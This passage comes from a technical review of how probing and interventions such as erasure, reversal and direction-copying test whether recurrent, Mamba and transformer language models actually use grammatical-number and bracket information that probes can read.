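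Which layers a probe can read also depends on the task. On a scale where chance is 0 and a perfect score is 100, probes for parity in the LSTM scored 20 at the third layer and 100 at the fourth, while probes for bracket depth scored 73 at the first layer and almost 100 at the second. Given the same brackets as input, a probe could read the type of the innermost open bracket from the third layer of a four-layer Mamba with 80% accuracy when the model was trained to output that type, but only with 50% accuracy, which is chance, when it was trained to output the depth. This contrast did not hold in models with 1.4 billion parameters, and Jiang's attempts to predict the profiles of three new tasks all failed. An LSTM's profile for part of speech is therefore weak evidence about where it encodes subject number.

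### Probing one vector and altering another

A probe and an intervention have to use the same vector. This is easy to get wrong in Mamba, because the standard software returns two vectors for each layer: the layer's own output and the residual stream before that output is added. The residual stream after the layer is their sum. A researcher who trains a probe on the earlier residual stream and then intervenes on the sum is applying the probe's direction to a vector it wasn't trained on. According to *Refit the Probe*, the mismatch is about 31% in the middle layers and over 90% at both ends of the stack.

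The mistake gives misleading results without producing an error message. It had made pretrained Mamba appear to have no fragile layer, and Jiang found the 46.3% drop at the twentieth layer only after correcting it. In an LSTM, the same mistake would be to train a probe on the memory cell and then alter the hidden state. Giulianelli and colleagues avoided it by altering each vector with a probe trained on that component.

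### Removing the number or reversing it

A researcher can also replace the subject's number with its opposite instead of removing it. Canby and colleagues compared these options in BERT and found reversal much more reliable. After a perfect removal, their independent checking probe should give "plural" a probability $p$ of 0.5, so the completeness of a removal is

$$c = 1 - 2\,\lvert p - 0.5 \rvert$$

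They measured how well the other noun's number survived as $s$, which they call selectivity, although it has nothing to do with Hewitt and Liang's measure of that name. Reliability combines the two:

$$R = \frac{2cs}{c + s}$$

In the final layer, iterative nullspace projection scored 0.33 for completeness, 0.78 for preserving the other noun's number and 0.46 for reliability. At that level of completeness, the checking probe still gave one option, singular or plural, a probability of about 0.83 on average. The linear reversal method, which used the same probes but pushed each vector across their boundaries, scored 0.83 for reliability.

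That does not prove the subject's number was still readable. A probe that predicted "singular" with high confidence for every sentence would give a completeness of 0, even though it could not tell singular subjects from plural ones. Canby and colleagues suggest that removal scores badly because English has no nouns without number, so the altered vectors are unlike any the checking probe was trained on. Jiang avoids this problem by training a new probe on the altered vectors.

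A new probe shows whether any linear information remains after erasure, while a probe trained on normal vectors shows how the altered vectors affect a component trained without them, as the network's later layers were. If erasing number leads to wrong verbs, some of the errors may therefore occur because the vectors are unusual, even when random removal does little harm.

Reversal produces more natural vectors, because "boy" and "boys" both exist. At most settings, the linear method made BERT choose the wrong verb almost every time, up from 1.4% of the time before. However, the method was applied in the final layer at the verb's position, where changing the grammatical number is close to changing the output itself.

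In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) tested every layer of several Pythia models on 29 grammatical tasks. They took pairs such as "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators" and copied the value along a single direction from one into the other. In the one-billion-parameter model, copying along a probe's direction shifted the log odds of the two continuations by 3.66 on average, compared with 0.03 for a random direction. Changing the value along one direction can therefore strongly affect the output, even though a probe may still be able to read the property after that direction is deleted.

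A direction trained to change the output had a much larger effect (10.74). But such a direction can also learn to produce arbitrary outputs. After Arora and colleagues corrected for this with a control task, the probe's direction scored higher (4.24 versus 3.34).

### Readable but apparently unused

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, seem to contradict Jiang. They trained small two-layer transformers to predict the next bracket in a nested sequence. A probe could partly read how many brackets were open (its predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth), but removing the directions it used had almost no effect. Preventing each closing bracket from attending to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random connection.

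Some of the disagreement comes from the tasks. Jiang's networks had to output the depth, whereas these had to predict a bracket. The right closing bracket depends on the type of the innermost open one and mostly not on how many others are open, so these networks may well not have needed the depth.

But the removal test in this study is also weak. A probe could read the type of the innermost open bracket with 100% accuracy, and the network needs this information, yet removing its direction from the residual stream also did much less harm than blocking attention. The test can evidently make a necessary property look unimportant, as Jiang argues. Sharma and colleagues did not report training new probes after the removal.

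They also removed two of the directions for distance between brackets. Doing this in the residual stream had no effect, but removing the corresponding directions from the vectors that the second layer uses to compute attention reduced attention to the matching bracket by 0.78 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network seems to use some of this information to decide where to attend, even if it does not use it directly to predict the next bracket.

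A small test of agreement used sentences with one subject, up to three other nouns and a final token at which the network had to produce the verb's number. The four networks tested were right in over 99% of cases, and probes could read the subject's number equally well. In three of the networks, blocking the connection from the final token to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth also used the first layer, and its accuracy fell to chance when the connection was blocked in both layers.

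Sharma and colleagues conclude that in natural language, too, what a probe can read differs from what the network uses. Their test does not show this for subject number, because they did not report removing the number directions. They did show that the networks need information from the subject and can obtain it in different layers after different training runs.

### Which LSTM results rest on interventions

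The main findings about subjects in LSTM language models do not all have the same kind of support.

| Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Number is easier to read from the second layer than from the first | Readability |
| The encoding of number changes form after the subject | Readability |
| ELMo encodes properties of the subject at later words | Readability |
| Some agreement errors begin at the subject | Readability, and an intervention there that corrected some verbs |
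| Units 776 and 988 keep number over long distances | Ablation of each unit, and recordings of its gates |
| Ten units follow the latest noun | Readability, and ablation of all ten together |
| Unit 1150 tracks sentence structure | Readability, its connections, and ablation of a group that includes it |

The comparison of layers is the weakest evidence about what the network uses. If a researcher erased grammatical number from the first layer before it reached the second, agreement would fail no matter how well a probe can normally read number from the second layer.

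Jiang's criticism does not affect the intervention by Giulianelli and colleagues, which took a step along the probe's gradient and did not depend on erasing number. The intervention still shows that the network responds to the directions the probes found, but not how much the network normally relies on them.

Removing unit 776 removes only one direction, so number may well have remained readable elsewhere in the layer. The conclusion about the unit still holds, because whatever information remained was not enough for the network to choose the right verb after "the boys near the car". The criticism matters more for the units that had little effect when Lakretz and colleagues removed them one at a time, since other units may hold copies of the number. Units 79 and 498, which De Cao and colleagues found by searching for groups of units, may be examples.

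A two-layer LSTM can carry "plural" from one word to the next only in four vectors, the hidden state and memory cell of each layer. How much each vector contributes to the choice of verb remains unknown.

None of the LSTM studies in the table erased number from a whole vector. Erasing it at a single word might not be enough, because the other layer could supply the number again at the next word. In BERT, Elazar and colleagues found that later layers often recovered part of the erased information. A researcher would need to erase the number at every word from "near" onwards, train new probes to check the result, and compare it with random removal. Reversing the number in one vector at a time may be more practical, since 100 rounds of erasure were not enough even for Jiang's much smaller LSTMs. If reversing it in the second layer's memory cell changed "greet" to "greets", but reversing it in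 the first layer's did not, that would be direct evidence that the network uses the second layer's memory for the verb.
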